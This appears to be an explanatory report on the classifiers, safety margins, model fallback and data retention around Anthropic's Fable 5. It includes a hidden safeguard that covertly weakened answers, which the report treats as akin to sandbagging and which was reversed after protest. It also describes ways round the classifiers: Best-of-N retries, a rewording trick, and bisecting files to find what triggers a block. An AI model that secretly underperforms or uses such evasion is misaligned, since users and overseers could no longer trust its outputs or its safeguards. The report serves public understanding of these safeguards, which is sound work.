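Cunningham and colleagues compared the cost and refusals of four systems, taking the cost of separate request and answer classifiers as 100%:

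| System | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The researchers measured the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a trial that ran alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. In its summary of the work, Anthropic estimated that guarding Claude Opus 4.0 with the system would take about 1% more computing.

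Anthropic also described the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. In the researchers' table, the newest system refused slightly more than the two before it. These small differences may mean little because the systems guarded different models. The probe's clear benefit was lower cost.

These rates are a poor guide to Fable 5 because the earlier systems were built to detect help with weapons, a much narrower target than hacking or most of biology. Anthropic hasn't published the weights, thresholds or classifier size for Fable 5's cybersecurity detector, so the formula above only shows how such a system can work.

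OpenAI's first stage is different. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determines whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines those that are. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead. Detecting a topic is easier, but a topic filter also sends harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework, to the second classifier.

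### What is unknown about the biology detector

Anthropic says it revised the biology classifier in August 2026. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then made new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

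These are the steps of the 2025 method, so the biology detector probably shares other features with the published systems. But Anthropic's account doesn't mention a probe or a second stage, and it doesn't include a threshold or any false positive or false negative rates. The help page for the Fable models lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September, but it doesn't give figures either.

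Some of this information could help an attacker get around the classifier, which is a reason to keep it private. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system for the same reason. An overall error rate would help an attacker much less than the threshold or training data would. Without an error rate, biologists can't tell whether the detector blocks their questions because of Anthropic's rules or by mistake.

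### What the classifiers read

According to the help page, the classifiers review everything the model reads, not just the user's latest message. This includes files, web search results, content from connected services and the memory Claude keeps about a user. They can also block an answer after Fable 5 has begun to write it.

If the classifiers skipped attachments, an attacker could put a request for malware in a text file and ask Fable 5 to follow the instructions in it.

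The drawback is that a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. Suppose an office manager asks for a summary of last month's files, and one of them is a security consultant's report with samples of malicious code. Requesting the summary and keeping the report are both harmless, but the classifier has to judge the code along with the request. The manager may not be able to tell which file caused the block. Anthropic suggests editing the message before trying again, but that would help only if the edit kept the model from reading the report.

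### The safety margin

A detector like this one produces a score, and Anthropic has to set the threshold above which the system blocks a request. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set most thresholds by limiting false alarms. They adjusted each classifier until it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. They instead set the small first classifier in their two-stage system to flag the vast majority of known attacks, because its false alarms only used some computing time.

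For Fable 5, Anthropic prioritized catching harmful requests even in the final decision to block. It made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose, much larger than in any previous launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In cybersecurity, the margin overlaps heavily with the low-risk dual-use tier.

The margin protects against the classifier's ordinary mistakes and also makes jailbreaks less useful. In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 100, truly dangerous requests score 70 or more, and a clever prompt can lower a score by 15 points. With a threshold of 65, an attacker could lower a request's score from 75 to 60 and get an answer. With a threshold of 40, that request would still be blocked, with 20 points to spare. The trick would work only on requests that originally scored below 55, which Anthropic doesn't much mind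 Fable 5 answering.

Anthropic placed the jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including the one from Amazon's researchers, in this minor category. They reached the margin, or sometimes ambiguous territory, but not the behaviour the company most wants to prevent. The margin worked as it should, but every day it inconveniences people whose requests score between 40 and 65.

Anthropic wanted such a large margin partly so that it could release the model early. It also expected determined attackers, since criminals can make money from cyberattacks and Fable 5's underlying model is very good at them. Anthropic can adjust the margin later by moving the threshold, but this reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, it has to retrain the classifier so that the scores for harmless and harmful requests are further apart.

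Although the classifiers had improved, Anthropic kept a wider margin when it released Fable 5.1 at the end of August, because the new model was more capable in cybersecurity. The updated safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### Three calculations with invented numbers

Small percentages are easy to misread when a service handles many requests. The numbers in the next three examples are invented because Anthropic hasn't published the real ones for Fable 5.

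Suppose the probe flags 5% of a million requests, and the second stage blocks a tenth of those. Of the 50,000 flagged requests, the system blocks 5,000, or 0.5% of the total, and lets Fable 5 answer the other 45,000. If the probe blocked everything it flagged, ten times as many users would lose their answer from Fable 5. The second-stage classifier, which takes more compute, runs on only one request in twenty.

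However, the second stage can't catch a harmful request that the probe has missed, so it makes sense for the probe to flag so much. If the probe catches 99% of harmful requests and the second stage catches 99% of those it receives, the system catches about 98%.

Suppose that 100 of the million requests are harmful, and that the whole system detects 99% of harmful requests and falsely flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

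| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the detector's roughly 5,100 blocks are correct, or about 2%, even though it stopped all but one of the harmful requests. There are so many harmless requests that a false alarm on one in 200 of them produces far more blocks than the harmful requests do. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect, because the result depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, about two-thirds of the same detector's blocks would be correct.

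Catching more harmful requests would hardly change the 2%, because even a detector that caught all 100 would add only one correct block. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms and raise the share of blocks that are correct to about 17%. Even then, a block would be weak evidence of bad intent, and treating everyone who triggered one as a suspect would be unfair to most of them.

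Even with a low false-alarm rate, the chance of an interruption grows over a long session. If the rate is 0.1% per request and a programmer sends 50 harmless requests, the chance that all 50 get through is 0.999^50, or about 95%. The programmer therefore has about a 5% chance of at least one interruption.

Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions gives little information about how often individual requests are blocked. A 5% session rate could result from blocking 0.1% of requests in sessions of 50 requests, or 0.5% in sessions of ten.

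The calculation assumes that requests are independent, but real requests aren't. If a project contains a file that looks like malware, the classifier may flag it repeatedly. For a given rate per request, this concentrates the interruptions in fewer sessions, which are then interrupted much more often. A programmer building a shopping site might go months without a block, while one who maintains a password manager might get several in an afternoon.

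### Other safeguards and the 30-day rule

Small chances add up over an attacker's repeated tries, as they do over a programmer's long session. In a Best-of-N jailbreak, an attacker resubmits a prompt with small changes, hundreds of times if necessary, until one version gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through (another invented number), 500 independent tries would give the attacker about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

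A classifier that evaluates one conversation at a time may not detect that the same person has already made 400 failed attempts. Anthropic therefore also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, restricts who can use the less guarded versions, and analyses past traffic for patterns of misuse. That analysis could reveal a run of near-identical prompts, or a data-extortion campaign spread over many harmless-looking requests.

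To analyse past traffic, Anthropic has to keep it. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations the company already kept. It did affect organisations with zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and answers. They could turn on retention only for the workspaces where they wanted Fable 5.

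For a hospital or a law firm, that is a much bigger concession than an occasional answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised not to use the data for training or for any purpose unrelated to safety, though it does use it to find false positives. By default, no employee can read a stored conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

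By November, Anthropic had loosened the rule for some customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary option for eligible organisations to use the Fable models with zero data retention in their internal business applications. The option is meant to serve until Anthropic introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a planned system that will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The live classifiers still check these customers' traffic, but Anthropic loses much of its ability to search past requests for attacks spread over many of them. Limiting the option to internal applications reduces that risk, since an outside attacker has fewer chances to send hundreds of prompts through a company's private software than through a public chatbot.

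## Answering a flagged request with a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 stops. Anthropic's apps could then refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model, or pause until the user chooses what to do. Anthropic made passing it to the weaker model the default. This works only if that model is good enough for harmless users without being able to give attackers what Anthropic wants to withhold.

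### Refusing, switching or pausing

Refusing a flagged request gives an attacker no help. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5.5, which it offers to the public. In an example OpenAI published, a user who asks for an exploit for a known flaw gets only a notice about a possible cybersecurity risk and a suggestion to rephrase. But a refusal also denies help to people whom the classifier flags by mistake, and Fable 5's wide safety margin means there are many of them.

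A model can also refuse in part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training that coding model to "safe-complete" high-risk requests, or answer as helpfully as it can while leaving out the dangerous details. A penetration tester might get an explanation of a flaw but no working code. The drawback is that this method relies on the strong model to filter its own answer, so a successful jailbreak gives the attacker the strong model's help.

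When a request switches to Opus 4.8, a user flagged by mistake still gets a complete answer. An attacker may get one too, but this gives them little they didn't have before, since anyone could already select Opus 4.8 in the app.

Opus 4.8 continues from whatever Fable 5 wrote before the classifier fired. In the test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifier fired after an average of 27 turns. Those turns could contain useful groundwork, though Opus 4.8 would still have to do the hard part of the exploit itself.

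A pause leaves the choice to the user, which is most valuable in long projects. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. A programmer halfway through restructuring a large codebase might rather reword one message than let a weaker model edit the files. But if the programmer has left the task running overnight, a pause stops the work until they return.

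Anthropic said it chose fallback to spare users an outright refusal. Opus 4.8 was also the model Anthropic recommended to security professionals for dual-use work, provided they had joined its verification programme.

The argument for fallback is weaker for someone who needs Fable 5 in particular, such as a biologist whose problem Opus 4.8 has already failed to solve. That person gets an answer they could have had at half the price. Still, compared with a refusal, they lose only the time it takes to read the answer.

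### How far Opus 4.8 lags behind in hacking

Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5, on several cybersecurity tests. It ran Mythos 5 with the safeguards off.

| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build an exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine, scored on 16 milestones | 5.56 | 10.75 |
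| Firefox 147 | Turn a known crash into a working exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% |

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, and each model got one attempt at each. The model receives a general description of a flaw in an open-source program and has to find an input that triggers it. The description identifies the kind of mistake to look for, which removes much of the difficulty. Opus 4.8 made the program crash in 95.7% of tasks and Mythos 5 in 99.4%, though not always by triggering the described flaw.

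ExploitBench requires much more. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, which shows what was wrong, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. The 16 milestones run from reaching the faulty code and crashing it, through reading and writing memory at will, to running any code the attacker chooses. V8's defences stay on. The scoring software repeats the attack with memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by reusing an address that happened to work once.

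Mythos 5 managed to run its own code using more than half of the flaws. It scored 10.75 in runs where the test software prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. It scored 10.44 without those prompts, so they explain very little of its lead.

In the Firefox test, a model starts with 50 groups of crashes that an older Claude model found. It has to work out which crashes are usable and develop one into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It earns half marks for controlling a register, a small slot where a processor keeps a value it is working on, and full marks only for a complete exploit. In 250 attempts, Mythos 5 produced 221 complete exploits and Opus 4.8 produced 22. Opus 4.8 often controlled a register but rarely went on to run code.

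This pattern suggests why the gap is so much wider for building exploits than for reproducing flaws. Triggering a flaw takes one success, but an exploit is a chain of steps that fails if any step fails. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 60% of its exploits, while a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will finish about 11%. These numbers are invented, and real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but the example shows how a modest difference in skill can become a very large difference in results.

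Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz, a collection of open-source programs, fits this explanation. Opus 4.8 did fairly well at causing crashes. On the harder task of writing data to memory that should be off limits, it succeeded on 18.2% of targets and Mythos 5 on 32.4%. Mythos 5 reached the highest grade, taking control of which instructions the program runs, on 13 targets. Only one of Opus 4.8's runs got further than writing to memory, and it didn't reach the highest grade.

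The gap between the models also depends on the scoring. Opus 4.8 scores about half as much as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, but a tenth as much on the headline Firefox figure, which counts only finished exploits. An unfinished exploit is of little use to an attacker who can't complete it, so the Firefox figure is probably the better guide to what an unskilled attacker loses when the app switches models. The ExploitBench figure is more relevant for a skilled attacker who could finish the exploit by hand.

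From these results, Opus 4.8 looks weak enough at what worries Anthropic most, but it can still help with simpler attacks. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that tried to get various models to carry out short offensive tasks, some as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8, even with that model's normal safeguards on, and on 5% with Fable 5. Fable 5 presumably refused flagged requests in this test instead of falling back, since Opus 4.8 would otherwise have completed many of them. In the apps, fallback therefore restores some of the simple help that Fable 5's classifiers withhold.

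Anthropic can let Opus 4.8 answer flagged requests because it aims to withhold abilities that only Mythos-class models have. It concluded that Fable 5 gives no cybersecurity uplift over Opus 4.8, so it published no separate results for Fable 5 on these capability tests. That conclusion is based on tests in which the classifiers fired throughout and nobody tried to evade them, so it applies to ordinary use and not to a successful jailbreak.

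Whether a substitute is weak enough also depends on what other models are available. In June, Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5, which averaged 4.44 milestones. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, though only in the configuration for approved security users. Opus 4.8 is now much further behind the frontier than it was at Fable 5's launch, and it still answers flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity.

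### The gap in biology

The evidence for a gap in biology is less precise. At launch, Anthropic reported that its scientists had compared molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 and Opus-class models without knowing which model wrote which, and had preferred Mythos 5's about 80% of the time. That rate doesn't show how much better Mythos 5's hypotheses were, and the comparison didn't directly measure weapons-related ability.

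The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 hardly matters for most everyday questions. Opus 4.8 can explain how a flu virus gets into a cell, so a student who asks about this loses little from the switch, but the switch doesn't protect anyone either. The gap matters for long research projects, where a model has to choose an approach, notice errors and recover from them.

Anthropic explains in a help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, that the newer Opus 5 needs no fallback for biology because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long, real-world research tasks. Opus 5.5, which is better at biology, does hand dual-use biology questions to Opus 5, so by autumn Anthropic was also using fallback between its Opus models.

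### When Opus 4.8 also blocks the request

A request can be blocked twice, because Opus 4.8 has its own classifiers. In cybersecurity, they block the two most dangerous of Anthropic's four tiers of requests. If both models' classifiers worked perfectly, fallback would produce answers only for requests in the two lower tiers, which Fable 5 blocks as part of its safety margin or by mistake.

If Opus also blocks the request, there is no third model to try. Anthropic's help page for the Fable models says the user can edit the message and send it again. Anthropic also suggests that people doing legitimate defensive work apply for the verification programme.

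Fallback helps users with harmless requests mainly because Opus 4.8's classifiers are narrower than Fable 5's. If both models had the same broad classifiers, Opus 4.8 would block most of the requests that Fable 5 passes to it.

### The switch in the apps

At launch, Anthropic's apps automatically reran a flagged request on Opus 4.8. The other details here come from a later version of the help page, which also covers Fable 5.2, so the apps may have worked differently in June.

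Suppose the administrator of an online shop is using Fable 5 to improve the website and asks for a script to scan the server for open ports. A classifier flags the request, and Opus 4.8 writes the script in the same conversation. The administrator then asks for a better layout for the product page, which has nothing to do with security. Opus 4.8 answers that too, because the model picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation.

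One false positive can therefore deprive the user of many answers from Fable 5. The administrator can select Fable 5 again at any time, but the conversation still contains the request for a port scan from an hour earlier, so even a question about page layout may trigger another fallback. Anthropic says that editing the previous message before trying again often helps.

Leaving the picker on Opus avoids repeated interruptions. If the app went back to Fable 5 after every answer, the same old message could cause another switch each time. But a user who doesn't notice the change may keep working with the weaker model for hours.

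Users can turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged". A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable 5 again or send the same message to a less capable model. The setting is on by default and covers the web, mobile and desktop apps as well as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In June, Anthropic had written that some of its interfaces switched models automatically and gave users no way to change this.

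The setting lets users decide whether they would rather be interrupted or get a weaker answer, which Anthropic can't decide for them. The default matters more, because many people never open the settings. Answering with Opus 4.8 is a reasonable default because someone with a quick question loses little, and someone with a long project has more reason to look for the setting.

### How Fable 5 behaved with the switch on

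Most of Anthropic's alignment tests used the model without classifiers or fallback. For a smaller audit, Anthropic tested Fable 5 as the public would use it, along with Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three had the misuse classifiers in use in early June. The investigator, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual training to decline harmful requests, tried to get each model to assist with misuse in about 440 investigations of at most 50 actions each.

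Requests to Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in more than half of the conversations. This rate is far higher than the launch figure of under 5% of sessions, and it should be, because every investigation was an attempt at misuse. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts concerned fields the new classifiers cover, so the conversations without a fallback were not necessarily failures.

Overall, Fable 5 seemed less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or the other recent models. This is somewhat surprising, because Opus 4.8 should treat a request from Fable 5 much like one sent directly by a user. The improvement may have come from the requests Fable 5 answered itself, but Anthropic didn't break down the scores by which model answered.

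The audit is modest evidence. An investigator limited to 50 actions is a much weaker test than a person who spends days on a jailbreak, and the same model conducted and scored the investigations. The audit also measured how far the models cooperated with misuse but not how much damage their answers could do, and the case for fallback depends on Opus 4.8's answers being less dangerous even where it is just as willing to give them.

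In a much broader test, switching models made no measurable difference to safety. Anthropic sent single harmful requests from 16 policy areas to Fable 5, with its classifiers and fallback on, and to Mythos 5. Fable 5 responded safely to 96.94% and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. Many of the areas, such as violent extremism and child safety, are outside the fields that trigger a fallback, so safe responses there depend on the model's own training.

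Anthropic notes that fallback makes Fable 5's overall behaviour a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. A company that tests Fable 5 before adopting it is therefore testing both models, in proportions that depend on what its staff ask about.

### Earlier and later designs at OpenAI

OpenAI did this before Anthropic. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, four months before Fable 5, and as a precaution treated it as its first model with high cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its Codex programming tool, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills.

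OpenAI had a similar reason to avoid outright refusals, because its monitor made many mistakes. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37.1% of the user prompts it flagged were high-risk or harmful, and only 24.1% of the flagged answers were. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous requests, as Anthropic later did.

Anthropic's classifiers judge a conversation, and a flagged user can go straight back to Fable 5 in a new one. OpenAI's checks at first applied to accounts, so a flagged developer could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex and have to verify their identity to regain it. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. Account-level checks make it harder for an attacker to keep trying, but they also make each false alarm much more disruptive for the user.

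OpenAI also introduced the switch before all of its apps displayed notices about it. A subscriber posted a log from 12 February that showed GPT-5.2 answering, in a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The subscriber had noticed only because the tool became slower and felt different, and later wrote that the rerouting returned even after they verified their identity.

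It's also less clear that OpenAI's substitute was much weaker. On the company's tests of attacks against simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of scenarios and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 passed 47%. But the 47% figure counts four new scenarios as failures, although OpenAI lists no GPT-5.2 results for them. On the 11 scenarios with results for both, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2 passed seven. The security company Irregular found no advantage for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2 did better on attacking networks (100% against 86%) and on finding and exploiting flaws (80% against 72%), and the two tied on evading defences. Irregular ran the models in different software, which may partly explain these results. Still, Anthropic has much stronger evidence of a gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

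An even earlier OpenAI system switched models to improve the answer, whereas Anthropic's fallback deliberately makes some answers worse. In September 2025, ChatGPT began sending sensitive and emotional messages to other models, which OpenAI (2025) considered better suited to someone in distress. Willison (2025) quoted ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, as saying that the switch lasted only for the message concerned. Many paying users were still angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they couldn't turn the system off and found it hard to tell when it had switched models.

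OpenAI described a different approach for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra itself refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI considers high-risk. These users keep the strong model for everything else, even within the same conversation, and OpenAI doesn't have to maintain an older model as a substitute.

The risk is that Astra may fail to refuse. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI adds separate classifiers because training alone isn't enough. If a jailbreak gets past all of these safeguards, the attacker gets Astra's help. If Fable 5's classifiers hand a request to Opus 4.8 and the jailbreak works there, the attacker gets only the help Opus 4.8 can give.

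OpenAI pauses Astra mainly to guard against the model's own unauthorised actions. If a monitor detects one in ChatGPT or Codex, the app may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. In software built on OpenAI's API, where there may be nobody to ask, the task stops.

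## Telling users when a safeguard has acted

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic told users when Opus 4.8 had answered a question about hacking or biology. It did not tell them when a safeguard acted on a request about building frontier AI models. In those cases Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic had deliberately limited how much it could help. Researchers protested within hours. Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would replace the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

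### What users could see on launch day

In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users when a safeguard acted on requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. The company disclosed the safeguard on AI development only in the 319-page system card, where it also wrote that users would not see this safeguard act.

Some reports confused the two arrangements. Tech Jack Solutions, like TechSpot, wrongly reported that requests close to biosecurity also fell back without any visible sign. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) incorrectly stated in Fortune's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the hidden safeguard moved AI researchers to a less capable model. Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would not fall back in these cases. A day earlier, Goldman (2026) had correctly reported in Fortune's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude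 Fable 5* that the user got a weakened answer from Fable 5 itself.

A silent switch to Opus 4.8 would at least have given the researcher the best answer that model could produce. With the hidden safeguard, nobody outside Anthropic could know how good the answer was meant to be.

### How the hidden safeguard worked

The original passage is no longer in the system card, but Willison quoted most of it the day after launch. When Anthropic's system detected a request about frontier AI development, it kept Fable 5 running but reduced its ability to help. Anthropic's examples of how it could do this were modifying the prompt, using steering vectors and applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

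The simplest method is to modify the prompt. The system rewrites or adds to the text the model receives, perhaps with an instruction to keep the answer general. The user sees only their own message and the reply.

A steering vector changes the model's activations while it works. Researchers can make one by running a model on expert code and on careless code, then subtracting the average activations for the expert code from those for the careless code. Adding the result pushes the model towards carelessness:

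new activations = old activations + *s* × steering vector

The number *s* sets the strength. A small value might make the code slightly less efficient, while a very large one can make the model incoherent.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often extra ones, and leaves most or all of the original weights unchanged. A company could, for instance, train extra weights that make a model worse at designing AI chips, then switch them on only for flagged requests.

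Anthropic didn't say which of these methods it used or how much worse the answers became. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quoted more of the passage, where Anthropic said that it expected little other effect on the model's behaviour and that Claude would still respond helpfully.

Suppose an engineer asks for code to spread a model's training over 1,000 chips. With a visible fallback, the engineer sees that Opus 4.8 wrote the code and can decide whether to use it, rewrite it or try another company's model. Under the hidden safeguard, Fable 5 writes the code, which might waste a tenth of the chips' time. The engineer would probably assume that was an ordinary mistake.

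Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have been affected much more often than the overall rate. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower the share, but even at ten times the average it would have been about 3%.

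### The protest and the reversal

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and had recently led work at the research institute AI2, called the hidden limits "appalling" in a post that Goldman quoted. He explained why in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He accepted the visible filters on hacking and biology as frustrating but consistent. But he wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told is "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in other areas. Anthropic adopted essentially that design within two days.

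Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, thought the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that people developing AI to fight cancer or Alzheimer's disease would also get worse help. Anthropic intended the safeguard to be narrow enough to avoid this. But a medical team training its own large model might need the same infrastructure as a frontier developer, and if the system flagged the team's work by mistake, the team would not have known.

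Anthropic announced the reversal on Wednesday 10 June. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic also said it was keeping the restriction because it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to get more out of their own AI chips and erode the American lead. That is a reason to block such requests, but it doesn't explain why ordinary customers shouldn't be told about a block.

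Few people can have seen the new notices in June, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the 12th. The announcement still changed the dispute. Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly but wrote that this did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but said it would be much better to drop the whole category. The matter was mostly solved according to thezvi, who praised Anthropic for not first defending the mistake in public.

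On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card and listed the changes at the front. It rewrote the description of the safeguard, removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version, and kept an account of the safeguard's effects on the model's welfare. The list includes the change in the safeguard's behaviour but omits that Anthropic had hidden the first version from users. The new description leaves out the 0.03% estimate and gives no figure for the visible version, so readers can't tell how many more requests the change affected.

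### What a notice gives away

Anthropic gave a practical reason for secrecy in a post that Willison quoted. People can probe a visible safeguard by repeatedly rewording a request and seeing whether the safeguard still triggers. Building one that can withstand a lot of this probing takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

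A notice can help users find what triggered the classifier. Suppose a single line in a 1,000-line file triggers it. The user can send half the file, see whether the notice appears, and keep halving whichever part contains the trigger. About ten tries are enough to find the line, because 2^10 is 1,024. Without the notice, the user would have to judge whether the classifier had acted from the quality of each answer, which varies anyway. Fable 5's classifiers consider the whole conversation, so finding the cause of a real block would usually be harder, but the notice would still help.

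Some users were already experimenting with their wording. One, quoted by thezvi, claimed that Fable 5 would help with research on how models work if the request kept mentioning "safety reasons" and never used the word "improve". The blogger suspected that such users were mostly joking or guessing, but pointed out that people with bad intentions can learn the same way.

Anthropic needs a wide safety margin here, as it does in cybersecurity, to make small changes of wording less useful for getting past the classifier. A visible safeguard can therefore cause more fallbacks for harmless users than a hidden one, at least until the classifier improves.

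Still, secrecy would have offered little protection against a well-funded competitor. Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, so such a company could have sent the same task in dozens of different wordings, run the resulting code and compared how well it worked. A university group could rarely afford to do that. The hidden safeguard would therefore probably have worked best on the people least able to check for it, who were also the least likely to build a frontier model.

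### What secrecy costs the user

People who know that a company sometimes secretly weakens answers have reason to doubt even the answers it hasn't touched. Suppose 5% (an invented figure) of Fable 5's answers were poor for ordinary reasons, and the safeguard spoiled another 0.03%. The safeguard would cause only about one in 170 poor answers, but users couldn't tell which ones.

While accepting Anthropic's point about probing, thezvi argues for a visible safeguard mainly because a hidden one could make users worry about requests it didn't affect. If users worried about 3% of their requests, a hundred times as many as the safeguard affected, that would be worse than openly switching models on 0.3%. A user who sees the switch still gets a full answer from Opus 4.8 and has no reason to worry about their other requests.

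The argument for telling users is especially strong in research, where a weakened answer can affect work beyond the conversation. A team might ask Fable 5 to implement a new training method, get code that runs badly and conclude that the method doesn't work. If the team knew that Opus 4.8 had written the code, they could repeat the test with a different model before giving up on the method.

Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about. When Anthropic announced the change, it asked people to report wrongly flagged requests through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down in its apps or an appeal form for the API. With the hidden safeguard, Anthropic would have had to find the errors itself, and outsiders couldn't check its claim that there were very few.

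*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, raises a broader concern. Anthropic describes how it wants the model to behave in Claude's constitution, which is separate from the constitutions it uses to train classifiers. It asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, and not to sandbag, which means doing worse on purpose while appearing to try. Even if Anthropic trained Fable 5 to follow this rule perfectly, it could still give users sandbagged answers by altering the model while it runs.

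The same techniques could make an honest model less honest on one sensitive question, or make an impartial model favour a government. A company could apply them to a single political party or person, and a government could press it to do so. Forethought therefore wants AI companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, so that an employee who discovers one has clear grounds to report it. It also proposes a "system spec", commitments that cover the whole deployed system as well as the model's training.

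Anthropic disclosed its safeguard, so it did not do what Forethought fears most. But it did so in a paragraph deep in a long technical document, which is a poor way to inform customers. Forethought's pledge would require prominent disclosure.

In Anthropic's defence, thezvi notes that every AI company suppresses some kinds of output in ways users can't see, for instance by training models to avoid sex and violence. That's true, but those limits usually apply to everyone. They're also easier to notice, because a user who asks for a violent scene can see that the result is tame, while code that Anthropic has quietly made worse looks like a real attempt.

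The visible version is the better choice for this category because an extra fallback harms a user much less than an undetected fault in their work. The argument for secrecy is that it spares harmless users some of those fallbacks, but Anthropic hasn't published a measured false positive rate for either version.

### Concerns about the model's own welfare

Anthropic also considered whether the hidden safeguard might harm the model. Whether Claude has experiences that matter morally is an open question for Anthropic, which looks for signs of distress in case Claude does.

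Early prototypes of the safeguard made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly, and Anthropic reported apparent distress in the affected instances. The company compared this behaviour to "answer thrashing", in which a model repeatedly tries and fails to write the answer it intends. It then tracked outward signs of distress and used probes to look for distress in the model's activations. By these measures, the launched version caused no more apparent distress than running the model without the safeguard.

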